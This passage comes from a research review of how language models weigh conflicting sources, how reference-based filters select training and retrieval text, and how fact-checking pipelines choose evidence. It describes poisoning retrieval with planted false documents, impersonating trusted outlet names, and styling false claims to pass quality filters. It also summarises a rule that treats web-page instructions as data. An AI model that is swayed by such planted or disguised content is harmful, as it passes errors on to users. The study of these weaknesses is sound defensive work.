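But the models made limited use of their own ratings. After they had rated the sites, their changes had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings and still only 0.089 with the experts' ratings. Better ratings would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the models often gave a site more or less weight than their own rating warranted.

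Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, also found a gap between how models rate sources when asked and how they use them. They asked 12 models directly which of two sources was better. In an indirect test, they showed the models two versions of a story with the same meaning, each labelled with a different news outlet, and asked which had higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would have had no basis for favouring either outlet.

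Several models, especially the larger ones, consistently favoured certain outlets, and models with strong preferences tended to favour the same ones. The match between direct and indirect preferences varied widely across models and types of source, so asking a model which sources it trusts is a poor way to predict which ones it will use.

Some of the preferences were sensible. In a similar test with research papers, models chose a paper labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% of the time when it was computer vision. Other preferences depended on superficial details. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its name, but only 53% of the time under its handle on the social network X. Some models also responded differently when the label gave an outlet's founding year instead of its age in years.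 Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this reliance on names by imitating a trusted source's name.

They also tested models on real articles from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same events. The outlets' names influenced the models' choices more than the articles' content did. Telling the models to disregard the source had little effect.

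### Repetition counts as confirmation

Knowledge from training can't settle a conflict between facts about invented people and places, like those in the experiments by Schuster and colleagues described earlier. After finding that repetition could reverse models' preferences between sources, they tested whether models were responding to the number of sources or to the amount of text. In each test, a government agency gave one answer and social media gave another:

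| How the social media answer appeared | Average change in the models' preference |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the text | 34 points |
| One account, with the same text twice | 30 points |
| Two accounts, named above a single copy | 6 points |

Lewis's argument about witnesses implies that a second report should matter only if it is independent of the first. The models did nearly the reverse. A single account could sway them by posting the same text twice, but adding a second account had little effect unless its text appeared separately.

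Instructing models to assess the sources and ignore repetition reduced the problem but usually didn't solve it. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a text was repeated. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference between sources. The method also worked for types of source that weren't in the training. In all these tests, the models chose between answers without reasoning step by step, so models that reason first might behave differently.

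### Statistics that cannot be right

Sometimes a model has the information to reject a claim but doesn't use it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity. In one example, most sources put a company's customer retention at about 82%, but an analyst who had studied 2,400 customers reported 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. That interval is impossible, because a sample of that size should give one about four percentage points wide, not 0.06.

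They measured the analyst's influence with an index:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) ÷ (analyst's estimate − average of the others)

Influence is 0 if the model agrees with the others and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was suspicious but still estimated 52% to 55%. The midpoint gives an influence of 0.86.

The analyst had more influence when it described a plausible method, and adding valid statistics increased that influence further. Impossible statistics should have added nothing, but they produced about 74% of the increase that valid statistics did. The analyst had very little influence when it described a method that didn't suit the subject, even though the description sounded technical.

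When Pradhan and Goley showed the models the retention claim alone and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the group conversation, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of cases, and they still endorsed the analyst in roughly half to three-quarters of those cases. The models recognized other errors less reliably. Most missed an impossible figure in a marketing example even when they saw it alone.

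To look for the cause, Pradhan and Goley trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on two of the models. When a model was given the claim alone, a probe trained on one subject could usually distinguish valid from impossible statistics in another, with an average score of 0.87 or 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. In the group conversation, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56, so the signal that the numbers were wrong had largely disappeared, at least in a form the probes could detect.

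When told to check the statistics, Sonnet 4.5 became about equally sceptical of valid and impossible ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same instruction reduced influence by 0.24 when the statistics were impossible but by only 0.05 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley conclude that no instruction made models properly selective, but the Opus result suggests that instructions can help some models.

### Telling a model how reliable a source is

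In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) tested whether three small models do better when they don't have to work out a source's reliability for themselves. They gave the models multiple-choice exam questions and added that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was correct. Even the dog's opinion made the suggested answer more likely. The professor had the most influence, and the friend and the dog had about as much as each other.

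On average, a hint multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by a roughly constant factor, whatever the model's initial probability. If the factor were 4, for example, an answer that started at 20% would rise to 50%, and one that started at 50% would rise to 80%. Independent evidence should affect beliefs this way, but the factor should depend on how reliable the source is. The formula that Dong and colleagues used for websites, nA/(1 − A), applies here with n = 3, the number of wrong answers. A hint from a source that is right 70% of the time should multiply the odds by 7. At 25%, which is chance, the hint should have no effect, and at 0% the model should rule out the suggested answer. Guo and colleagues told two of the models that a source had an accuracy of 25% or even zero, and both models still became much more likely to choose its answer. Both became less likely to choose X when told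 "the answer is not (X)", so they could respond to explicit negative information.

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026), six larger models used a source's track record well, but only within limits. Guan invented a village where two men forecast whether the river would rise. One had been right in 18 of the last 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models favoured the better forecaster's next prediction, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100.

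The men then explained other events in the village, such as a summer fever. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster more credit for natural explanations, such as nearby goat pens, but almost none for spiritual ones, such as the spirits of a burial ground. This could be reasonable. If a model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to spirits causing fevers, a source that multiplies the odds by nine raises that probability to less than 1%, which barely changes a rating on a 100-point scale.

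Guan therefore repeated the test with the model playing a villager in a world where spirits exist. This raised the ratings of spiritual explanations, but in four of those five models the better forecaster's record still counted for much less with spiritual explanations than with natural ones. The models also trusted his natural explanations less if he said that a river spirit helped him forecast, even though his record was just as good. This resembles expectation-based updating, because an implausible claim lowered trust in the person who made it.

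### A test on newer models

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, October 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The models had to work out which of two urns someone had chosen. One contained mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. A model saw one chip, and another participant reported the colour of a second. The reports were true 80% of the time, but the models had to estimate that rate.

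Suppose one urn contains 70% red chips, the other contains 30%, and the two are equally likely at first. If someone who tells the truth 80% of the time reports a red chip, the probability of the mostly red urn should rise from 50% to 62%. If the model instead sets the person's reliability at 50%, which Arnold and colleagues call declining to assess the person, the report has no effect.

Only the description of the participant varied. One version of GPT-5.6, set to reason at length, declined to assess Black participants 46% of the time and white participants 9% of the time. When it did assess them, it trusted Black participants slightly more (0.85 compared with 0.81). But its average trust over all sessions was lower for Black participants (0.69 compared with 0.78), because it had discarded so many of their reports. An audit that left out the declined cases would have found a bias in the opposite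 direction.

The pattern differed between models. Another version of GPT-5.6 declined to assess white participants more often, and Opus 5 never declined at all. In 54% of the sessions with Fable 5.1, a safety filter blocked the request before the model could answer. Describing participants by an irrelevant trait, such as being left-handed, also tended to increase the number of declined assessments.

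The original prompt defined a reliability of 0.5 as no information, which might have made models more likely to give that value. When the researchers removed the definition, models gave 0.5 less often, but still did for 27% of Black participants and 3% of white ones.

Here the models were relying less on facts from training than on a learned habit of avoiding judgments about certain groups. Telling a model to ignore the description made things worse, because it then declined to assess between 63% and 93% of every group, including participants with no description. Feedback worked much better in a twelve-round version, where a model learned after each round whether the report had been true. By the last rounds, the gap in trust between Black and white participants with identical records was below 0.02 in four of the five model set-ups tested. Scoring the models' estimates without revealing whether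 the reports were true usually made the models decline more often.

### How models could learn whom to trust

Training can teach a model to absorb more from some texts than from others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed this in *Implicit Meta-Learning May Lead Language Models to Trust More Reliable Sources* (2024). They trained models on definitions of made-up names, along with questions and answers about those names. One random string marked definitions that matched the answers, and another marked definitions that didn't. They then trained the models on new definitions with the same marks but without questions. The models learned more from definitions with the first mark, although nobody had told them what it meant.

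On the web, an outlet's name or a formal style could serve as the mark. If text with a certain feature usually helps a model predict other text, the model may learn to rely on that feature. This could lead to sensible trust in good sources, but the feature might also merely correlate with reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models learn to use popularity this way.

Later stages of training matter too. Khan and colleagues compared two models built from the same version of Llama, one with ordinary training in following instructions and the other trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Their preferences between sources differed markedly. Pradhan and Goley report that the later training they examined strengthened models' tendency to trust text that sounds rigorous, but did not teach them to check the numbers.

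Rewards for agreeing with users may have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues trained a small artificial model on a simple task and rewarded it for following hints, whether or not the source was informative. The model learned to follow even the uninformative source, though less strongly than the informative one. The researchers couldn't check whether this had happened in the language models they tested, because they had no access to earlier stages of those models' training.

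### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to use good judgment about search results and documents. For example, Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. The constitution doesn't say how much weight to give a website that contradicts what Claude learned in training.

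OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, treats web pages and tool outputs as untrusted by default. The model should regard any instructions in a web page as information, not commands. This protects against pages that try to take control of a model, but a page that doesn't try to can still contain factual errors.

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns developers that the model's own knowledge may contradict the text they supply. If they give it a premise such as "Crabs are fictional", it may revert to what it learned in training. Google Cloud recommends telling the model that the supplied text is the only source of truth for the session. This could stop a model from dismissing recent news as fiction, but a model that follows this instruction would also have to accept any errors in the text, including ones it could have recognized from its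 training.

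## Does filtering documents against a reference improve accuracy?

Filtering documents against a reference can improve a language model's answers, both when developers select web pages to train it and when a retrieval system selects pages for the trained model to use in answering a question. But most experiments include no true pages that contradict the reference, so they can't show how much correct information a filter removes.

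### Selecting training text that resembles a reference

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model, partly on pages from Common Crawl. Much of the web is spam, menus and repeated legal notices, so OpenAI selected pages with a classifier that scores text by its resemblance to a reference corpus.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier from OpenAI's description. For the reference text, they used 240 million words in equal parts from Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. The comparison text was the same number of words from random Common Crawl pages.

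The classifier gives a weight to each word and short sequence of words. The weight is positive if the words are more typical of the reference text and negative if they are more typical of random pages. To score a new page, the program adds up the weights to get a total *z*, then converts it into the probability that the page belongs with the reference text:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 2 gives a score of 0.88, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The rebuilt classifier correctly identified where about 92% of new test documents came from.

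Gururangan and colleagues then ran the school newspaper test mentioned earlier, scoring 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high schools. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher on a 100-point scale than one about food, after adjusting for length and use of pronouns. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points.

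Each feature of a school's location had a small effect on its newspaper's average score, but the effects add up. Doubling local home values raised the score by one point. By the study's estimates, a newspaper at a school in an entirely urban county, in an area where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, would score about 13 points higher than one at a similar school in an entirely rural county, in an area where those figures are 15% and $100,000. All the school and area characteristics together explained only 14% of the variation between newspapers.

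The researchers also tested whether the scores tracked factual reliability. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets that a rating website classed as factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it classed as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly, and many articles from unreliable outlets scored high. The ratings apply to whole outlets, so some articles from the unreliable ones may have been true, but a filter that scored true text higher should still have separated the two groups at least slightly.

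The classifier's scores did not match other measures of quality either. In a set of 12,100 essays from an English exam, the scores were related far more closely to an essay's topic than to the examiners' marks. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 67 points higher than essays on the comparison topic. The classifier also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays below prize-winning non-fiction, and even below amateur fan fiction.

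Such a filter doesn't reject corrections for contradicting Wikipedia, but it may discard them if they are written informally, as patients' forum posts about a drug's side effects might be.

### Which reference text works best?

Developers mainly want training text that produces a capable model. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, compared references by that standard. They kept the model and training method the same and varied only the data. For each reference, they trained a classifier, kept the 10% of web pages with the highest scores, and trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on those pages:

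| Reference text | Average on 22 tasks | MMLU exam |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with answers, and posts from "Explain Like I'm Five" | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Wikipedia, linked pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0% |

Posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, were, together with the instructions, a better guide to useful training text than Wikipedia. On the 22 tasks, 0 means random guessing and 100 a perfect score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, guessing gives 25%.

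Using Wikipedia as the reference may not have helped. RefinedWeb, a public dataset built with simple rules and no classifier of this type, scored 36.9 at the same scale. The comparison isn't exact, because Li and colleagues extracted the text from web pages differently. In tests on a smaller model, with everything else equal, the score without a classifier was 27.5. One method used a model trained on Wikipedia, books and research papers, and selected the pages to which it assigned high probability. This raised the score to 29.0, while the best classifier raised it to 30.2. Selecting pages by PageRank, a measure of popularity, lowered it to 26.1.

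Li and colleagues also tried training on trusted material directly, replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, research papers and similar sources. This raised the scores of models trained on three weakly filtered datasets by 1.4 to 2.2 points. But when they made the same replacement in their own filtered web pages, the score fell from 31.1 to 29.9.

These gains show that filtering can make a model more capable, but not that the selected pages were more accurate, because the tests score the model's answers. The study also found that human judgments of quality were of limited use in picking good training text.

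Resemblance can mislead partly because a classifier learns only what distinguishes the reference from ordinary pages, so it also gives low scores to reference documents that look like ordinary pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes this as implicitly filtering the reference itself, because the method gives more weight to the reference documents furthest from ordinary web text. If the reference were Wikipedia, for example, a chatty article about a television series might count for less than a formal one about a treaty.

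More recently, developers have chosen reference text by its effect on models. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a language model for phones and other small devices, starts from the hypothesis that text that improves a model is also good for training a filter. Its reference combines the two sources that worked best for Li and colleagues with real teaching materials, textbook-style text written by language models, selected web pages, and documents that a language model had rated highly. The developers could measure whether this reference produced a better model, but that did not establish whether the reference was true.

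### Educational value or Wikipedia style?

Many newer filters use a large language model's ratings of educational value as their reference. The model rates a sample of pages from 0 to 5. Developers then train a much smaller model to copy those ratings, because running the large one on billions of pages would cost too much.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether such filters respond to content or presentation. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information and change only how it was presented. Then they scored both versions with three filters:

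| Filter | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages that passed only after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

A page needed a score of 3 to pass. The average page scored far below that, so an extra 5% to 7% could be a large share of the training text. In another test with FineWeb-Edu, rewriting raised the average score in all 26 subject areas.

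A well-organized page may be more educational than a messy one with the same facts. The rewriting model may also have changed some of the information, as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge. To check the ratings, they had three people rate each of 100 documents, chosen from those whose scores had changed most. The people's ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than the large language model's, so part of the problem seems to come from the ratings that the small filters are trained to copy.

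Someone who wants to place a false claim in a model's training data could help it pass the filter by writing it up like an encyclopedia entry. The filter may also remove a true claim because it appears on a plain or untidy page, even if the reference agrees with it.

### Comparing a retrieved page with a trusted archive

Filters that run when a question is asked can compare the claims on web pages. The health search system by Upadhyay and Viviani, described earlier, scores each page by how far it supports a digest of sentences from PubMed Central (weighted 0.65) and how similar the two texts are (weighted 0.35).

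The result depends on what the archive contains. Suppose three web pages are all true, but the archive supports the first, has nothing on the second and contradicts the third. With invented values for support and similarity, their scores might be:

| True page | Support | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The archive agrees | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| The archive has no answer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
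| The archive contradicts it | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.35 |

A false page that repeats an error in the archive could also score 0.87 and rank above the second and third pages. The second page loses points even though the archive contains no evidence against it. The archive search always returns the closest sentences, whether or not they answer the question, so the program may not detect that the archive has no answer, as in the earlier example about 5G antennas.

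Google's 2022 check on featured snippets compares the highlighted words with several high-quality web pages instead of a single archive. This should reduce the chance that one mistaken article determines the result. But the check would still find no support for a recent discovery that only one page reports.

### Weighting documents by type of source

The simpler method mentioned earlier multiplies each document's relevance by a fixed weight for its type of source, without considering the document's claims. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose the weights by hand. Peer-reviewed research gets 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, posts by users 0.40 and AI-generated text 0.30.

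The weights raised precision from 0.48 to 0.72, but precision in this test measured whether documents were on topic, so the increase is not evidence of better accuracy. A better measure is how many false documents reached the top results. The researchers had planted ten documents with false or misleading medical claims among the 120. Across ten questions with five results each, planted documents made up 16 of the 50 results without the weights and 14 with them. On two of the questions, the results included more planted documents with the weights than without them.

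Even this small gain came from a favourable test. All ten planted documents were labelled "AI-generated" or "user-generated", two of the labels with the lowest weights. Suppose a false document has a relevance of 0.9. With the label "user-generated", it scores 0.36 and ranks below a peer-reviewed article with a relevance of 0.5, which scores about 0.48. If the false document's publisher labels it as a government page, it scores 0.81. The researchers found that documents with falsely elevated labels were harder to keep out.

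The weights don't depend on what a document claims. A correct blog post with a relevance of 0.9 scores 0.45, so it too would rank below the less relevant article, even if every journal agreed with it.

### How much depends on perfect labels?

*ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate filter on questions that require combining several facts. Answering one of them requires knowing that Leo Harris made a handshake deal with Walt Disney to use Donald Duck as a university mascot, and that Donald Duck was created in 1934. A planted false document claims that the deal was about Mickey Mouse and calls the Donald Duck version a popular misconception.

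The system first has a language model turn every document into triples of subject, predicate and object. The model then rates each triple's credibility from 0 to 10 by asking whether the subject and object exist and whether the stated relation between them is right. Jiang and colleagues describe no outside documents for this step, so the ratings appear to rest on what the model learned in training. The system combines them with the triple's relevance to the question:

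reliability = 0.4 × relevance + 0.6 × credibility

It selects the triples with the highest values and links them into chains that lead to an answer.

Suppose relevance and credibility are both scored from 0 to 1. A false triple with a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.1 gets a combined score of 0.42, while a true triple with a relevance of 0.6 and a credibility of 1.0 gets 0.84. But a true triple with a relevance of 0.9 also gets 0.42 if the model wrongly rates its credibility at 0.1, so the formula can't distinguish a false triple from a true one that was missing from the model's training data.

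The researchers tested the system on three sets of 1,000 questions. On one set, HotpotQA, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 18.9% of questions correctly without documents and 49.9% with documents from Wikipedia. Adding one false document per question lowered this to 19.3%, eliminating nearly all the benefit of retrieval.

ReliableRAG recovered much of the loss, but the size of the gain depended on where the credibility ratings came from. In what Jiang and colleagues call the ideal setting, every Wikipedia document got a 10 and every planted document a 1. In the other setting, a language model supplied the ratings. They also tried leaving out the evaluation step. The system can pass its answering model either the selected triples or the documents they came from:

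| What the answering model receives | No evaluation | Ratings by a language model | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 37.8% | 40.3% | 53.4% |
| Source documents | 24.1% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

Using the language model's ratings gave about a sixth of the possible gain with triples and a quarter with documents. The 2.5-point gain with triples could be due to chance, and on another set, 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy was slightly lower with the ratings (29.9%) than with no evaluation (30.1%). Just discarding the documents that the language model rated unreliable was almost as accurate on HotpotQA (38.6%) as the full system.

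The perfect labels also have a hidden advantage, because the questions, expected answers and good documents all come from Wikipedia, and the labels mark whether a document does too. If Wikipedia had been wrong about Donald Duck, the test would have counted the wrong answer as correct and treated a document with the right answer as misinformation. The test shows that a filter with a dependable list of good sources resists planted lies very well, but it includes no cases where the list is wrong.

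### Checking documents against the model's own knowledge

Other methods compare what a document states with what the model already believes. Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, train a model to decide when to answer and when to admit that it doesn't know. They divide questions into four groups:

| | The documents contain the answer | The documents do not |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows the answer | Answer | Answer from the model's own knowledge |
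| The model does not | Answer from the documents | "I don't know" |

Shin and colleagues sort the training questions by first asking the model each one several times without documents. If enough of its answers are right, they count the answer as known. Another language model, GPT-4o, then judges whether the documents contain or imply the correct answer. The labels therefore come from an answer key. In the fourth group, they train the model to prefer "I don't know" over a correct answer, because that answer could only be a lucky guess.

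Their method distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a real conflict. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that allows some belief to remain uncommitted. In that theory, we can measure the conflict between two sources by multiplying the beliefs they give to incompatible conclusions and adding up the products. Suppose a document gives a belief of 0.8 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", with 0.1 uncommitted:

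- If the model gives 0.1 to "yes" and 0.7 to "no", the conflict is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.57.
- If the model gives 0.1 to each and leaves 0.8 uncommitted, the conflict is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.09.

A single probability doesn't always distinguish balanced evidence from no evidence, since a 50% belief could mean either. A filter for web pages needs the same distinction, so that it doesn't treat a claim missing from its reference as one the reference contradicts.

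Shin and colleagues report that their method balances correct answers against justified refusals better than several others, including on a new test set based on events described in Wikipedia. But when a document contradicts an answer the model is confident in, it remains hard to tell which is wrong, because the conflict looks much the same either way. Training can teach the model which side is usually right, but settling an individual case requires evidence from another source.

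The study by Jiang and colleagues includes a related method, Knowledgeable-R1, which trains a model to rely on its own knowledge when documents mislead it. With one false document per question, the trained model answered 26.8% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 18.5% to 20.1% for three other models with no protection. The models differ, so the training may not account for the whole gap. The 26.8% is also well below the roughly 50% that ReliableRAG reached with perfect labels.

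### Do better sources lead to better answers?

SourceBench grades pages that AI systems and search engines have already selected, but doesn't filter them. Jin and colleagues collected 3,996 sources from 12 systems for 100 questions and had a language model grade each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures. Three measures concern content (relevance, factual accuracy and objectivity), and the other five are freshness, layout, and the standing of the author, the owner and the website.

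GPT-5 had the best overall score, 89.1 out of 100. Its sources averaged 4.77 for factual accuracy, compared with 4.22 for the top five results from Google Search, though Google's results were slightly more relevant to the questions. The search tool from Gensee, a company one of the researchers is affiliated with, came third overall.

Systems whose sources scored higher on factual accuracy tended to answer more HotpotQA questions correctly. This is weak evidence that better sources improve answers, because the comparison covers only nine systems and 20 questions, and a stronger model may be better at both choosing sources and answering questions. GPT-4o's sources ranked fourth overall, but it answered the fewest questions correctly.

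In a further experiment with DeepSeek, Jin and colleagues varied the model and the search tool separately. When a model that doesn't reason step by step used Gensee instead of a weaker search tool, its source score rose from 70.1 to 76.0. A reasoning model scored higher with the weaker tool (75.8) than with Gensee (74.1). In one case the researchers examined, the reasoning model identified gaps in the weaker tool's results and searched again.

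The grading scale limits what SourceBench can show about true claims outside the consensus. A page gets 5 for factual accuracy if it cites primary sources, such as government or scientific publications. A page gets 3 if it makes a plausible claim without evidence, and 2 if it presents a "fringe" theory, even if the theory later proves correct. To calibrate the grading model, two graduate students graded 45 pages by hand. The model's accuracy grades differed from theirs by 0.37 points on average, but the researchers also used those pages to choose the examples in the model's instructions, so the error on new pages may be larger.

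### A curated archive against the open web

The strictest filter allows only pages from the reference. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared such a system with open web search before Iceland's referendum of 29 August 2026 on resuming talks to join the European Union. The University of Iceland runs a public website that answers questions about the EU, with an archive of about 670 relevant articles that experts wrote between 2011 and 2013 and that have not been updated since.

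The researchers had a language model answer 287 questions twice, once from the archive and once by searching the web. Five social science students who had studied European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers:

| | Archive | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, all reviews | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Ready to publish with minor edits, all reviews | 52.4% | 67.3% |
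| Ready to publish with minor edits, if it answered the question | 87% | 72% |

Web search appears more accurate overall mostly because reviewers often marked a refusal as failing on several counts. When the systems did address the question, their factual accuracy did not differ significantly (89% for the archive and 85% for web search), although they had answered different sets of questions. By these figures, a user would get an accurate answer from the archive about 43% of the time and an inaccurate one about 5% of the time, compared with about 78% and 14% for web search. Which system is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

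In 87% of the reviews where the archive system failed to answer, its response stated that the archive didn't contain enough information. Users could then look elsewhere, whereas an agreement score can hide such a gap.

Web search cited weaker sources. Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of its answers, and 87 of their 110 objections were that a source was untrustworthy. The most common complaints were that a page was partisan or an opinion piece. Reviewers objected to a source in only 6% of the archive's answers, but the two percentages aren't comparable because reviewers could object to an archive article only for being out of date, not for being wrong from the start. The study therefore can't show how many errors the archive contains.

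The reviewers also judged each source as a whole rather than the individual claims taken from it, and a partisan website can be right about a particular fact. Web answers with a flagged source were free of invented information in 84% of reviews, compared with 92% for answers without one, a difference small enough to be chance. Another group might have flagged different pages, since only six answers had flags from two reviewers and the reviewers may have had their own views about the EU.

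Giving the model a list of trusted websites did little to improve its choice of sources. Its instructions were to prefer the listed sites and avoid blogs and partisan pages. When Einarsson and colleagues removed only the list in a separate test, the share of citations that went to listed sites fell from 21% to 12%.

Small technical changes could matter as much. In the reviewed system, none of the 287 web answers cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. The separate test used the same model and questions, but ran a few days apart and collected citations in a different format. RÚV received 50 citations in that test both with and without the list.

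Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting the web search system draw on the archive as well. They had left the archive off the list of trusted sites to test the other sources. Reviewers noticed several web answers that relied on a weaker page when the archive had a better one.

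## How do fact-checking pipelines choose their references?

A fact-checking pipeline finds a claim worth checking, retrieves evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. Its builders choose where the evidence may come from, which limits the verdicts the pipeline can reach. A pipeline that retrieves evidence only from Wikipedia can't confirm a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention. Builders have used encyclopedias, research abstracts, earlier fact-checks and the open web, and each choice leads to different mistakes.

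### A frozen encyclopedia

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built FEVER, a test set of 185,445 claims, from a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia. Annotators wrote claims based on sentences from popular articles and altered some of the claims, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. Other annotators, who hadn't seen the original sentences, labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label.

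A program taking the test has to do the same. The original program retrieved articles that shared words with the claim, picked the most similar sentences and passed them to a classifier. Some claims need more than one article. To confirm that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous US county, a program needs one article that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that gives the county's rank. The original program chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but it chose the right label and also found the right evidence for only 31.87%.

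Wikipedia covers many subjects, and a fixed copy lets researchers test every program on the same evidence, but it leaves a great deal out. For example, Wikipedia calls Shakira a Colombian singer. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to label the claim that she is Canadian "not enough info", because a person can have two citizenships. Under the local closed-world assumption, a program using a database that listed only Colombia would have marked the claim as false.

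Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used Wikipedia to grade biographies written by language models. They split each biography into *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and removed irrelevant ones. The score is:

FActScore = atomic facts that the reference supports ÷ all atomic facts in the text

An agreement score leaves out claims that the reference neither supports nor contradicts, but FActScore counts them as unsupported. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, of which Wikipedia supports 12, contradicts 3 and doesn't mention 5. Its agreement score is 12/15, or 0.8, but its FActScore is 12/20, or 0.6.

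Human annotators gave ChatGPT's biographies an average score of 58.3% and those of PerplexityAI, a chatbot that searches the web, 71.5%. Min and colleagues note that PerplexityAI could have earned a perfect score by copying the right Wikipedia page. To see why it lost points, they examined 30 of its unsupported facts. Thirteen each contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence. Another seven conflicted with a page as a whole, often because the page didn't mention something it would have mentioned if it were true.

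A claim's absence from Wikipedia is stronger evidence against it in some cases than in others. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions the other. That is a reason for doubt, since Wikipedia usually lists film roles. PerplexityAI also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. The absence of that claim is weaker evidence, since his page could easily have left out his donations.

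A frozen copy also goes out of date. According to *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024), the code that Min and colleagues released checks facts against a copy of Wikipedia from 1 April 2023. A biography that correctly reports someone's election in 2024 would lose a point. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, still uses Wikipedia as its reference.

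### When Wikipedia contradicts itself

FActScore assumes that the facts in its reference don't conflict with one another. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) tests how often they do, using a program called CLAIRE that takes one fact from Wikipedia and searches the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicts it. Out of 700 facts chosen at random from Wikipedia as of November 2024, CLAIRE flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those contradicted another statement.

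This is 3.3% of the facts, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. Semnani and colleagues call it a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions. It isn't Wikipedia's error rate, because a sampled fact may be the correct one of a contradictory pair, and a false statement doesn't count if no other statement contradicts it.

One of their examples shows how a claim can receive two verdicts. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, and a program that finds a passage with this date will mark the claim that he received it that year as supported. But a table in the article "Duke of Châtellerault" wrongly dates the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. A program that finds the table first could mark the same claim as refuted. Fact-checking programs often stop once they find evidence for either verdict, so the result can depend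 on the order of the search results.

The example comes from FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER. Semnani and colleagues estimate that evidence elsewhere in Wikipedia contradicts 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported in FEVEROUS. A program that finds this evidence and disagrees with the label would lose a point for a reasonable verdict.

Many contradictions are small. In a larger collection of 331 contradictory facts, 54.7% involved numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. CLAIRE can also help correct the reference. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with other tools, such as search engines and chatbots.

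### Research abstracts

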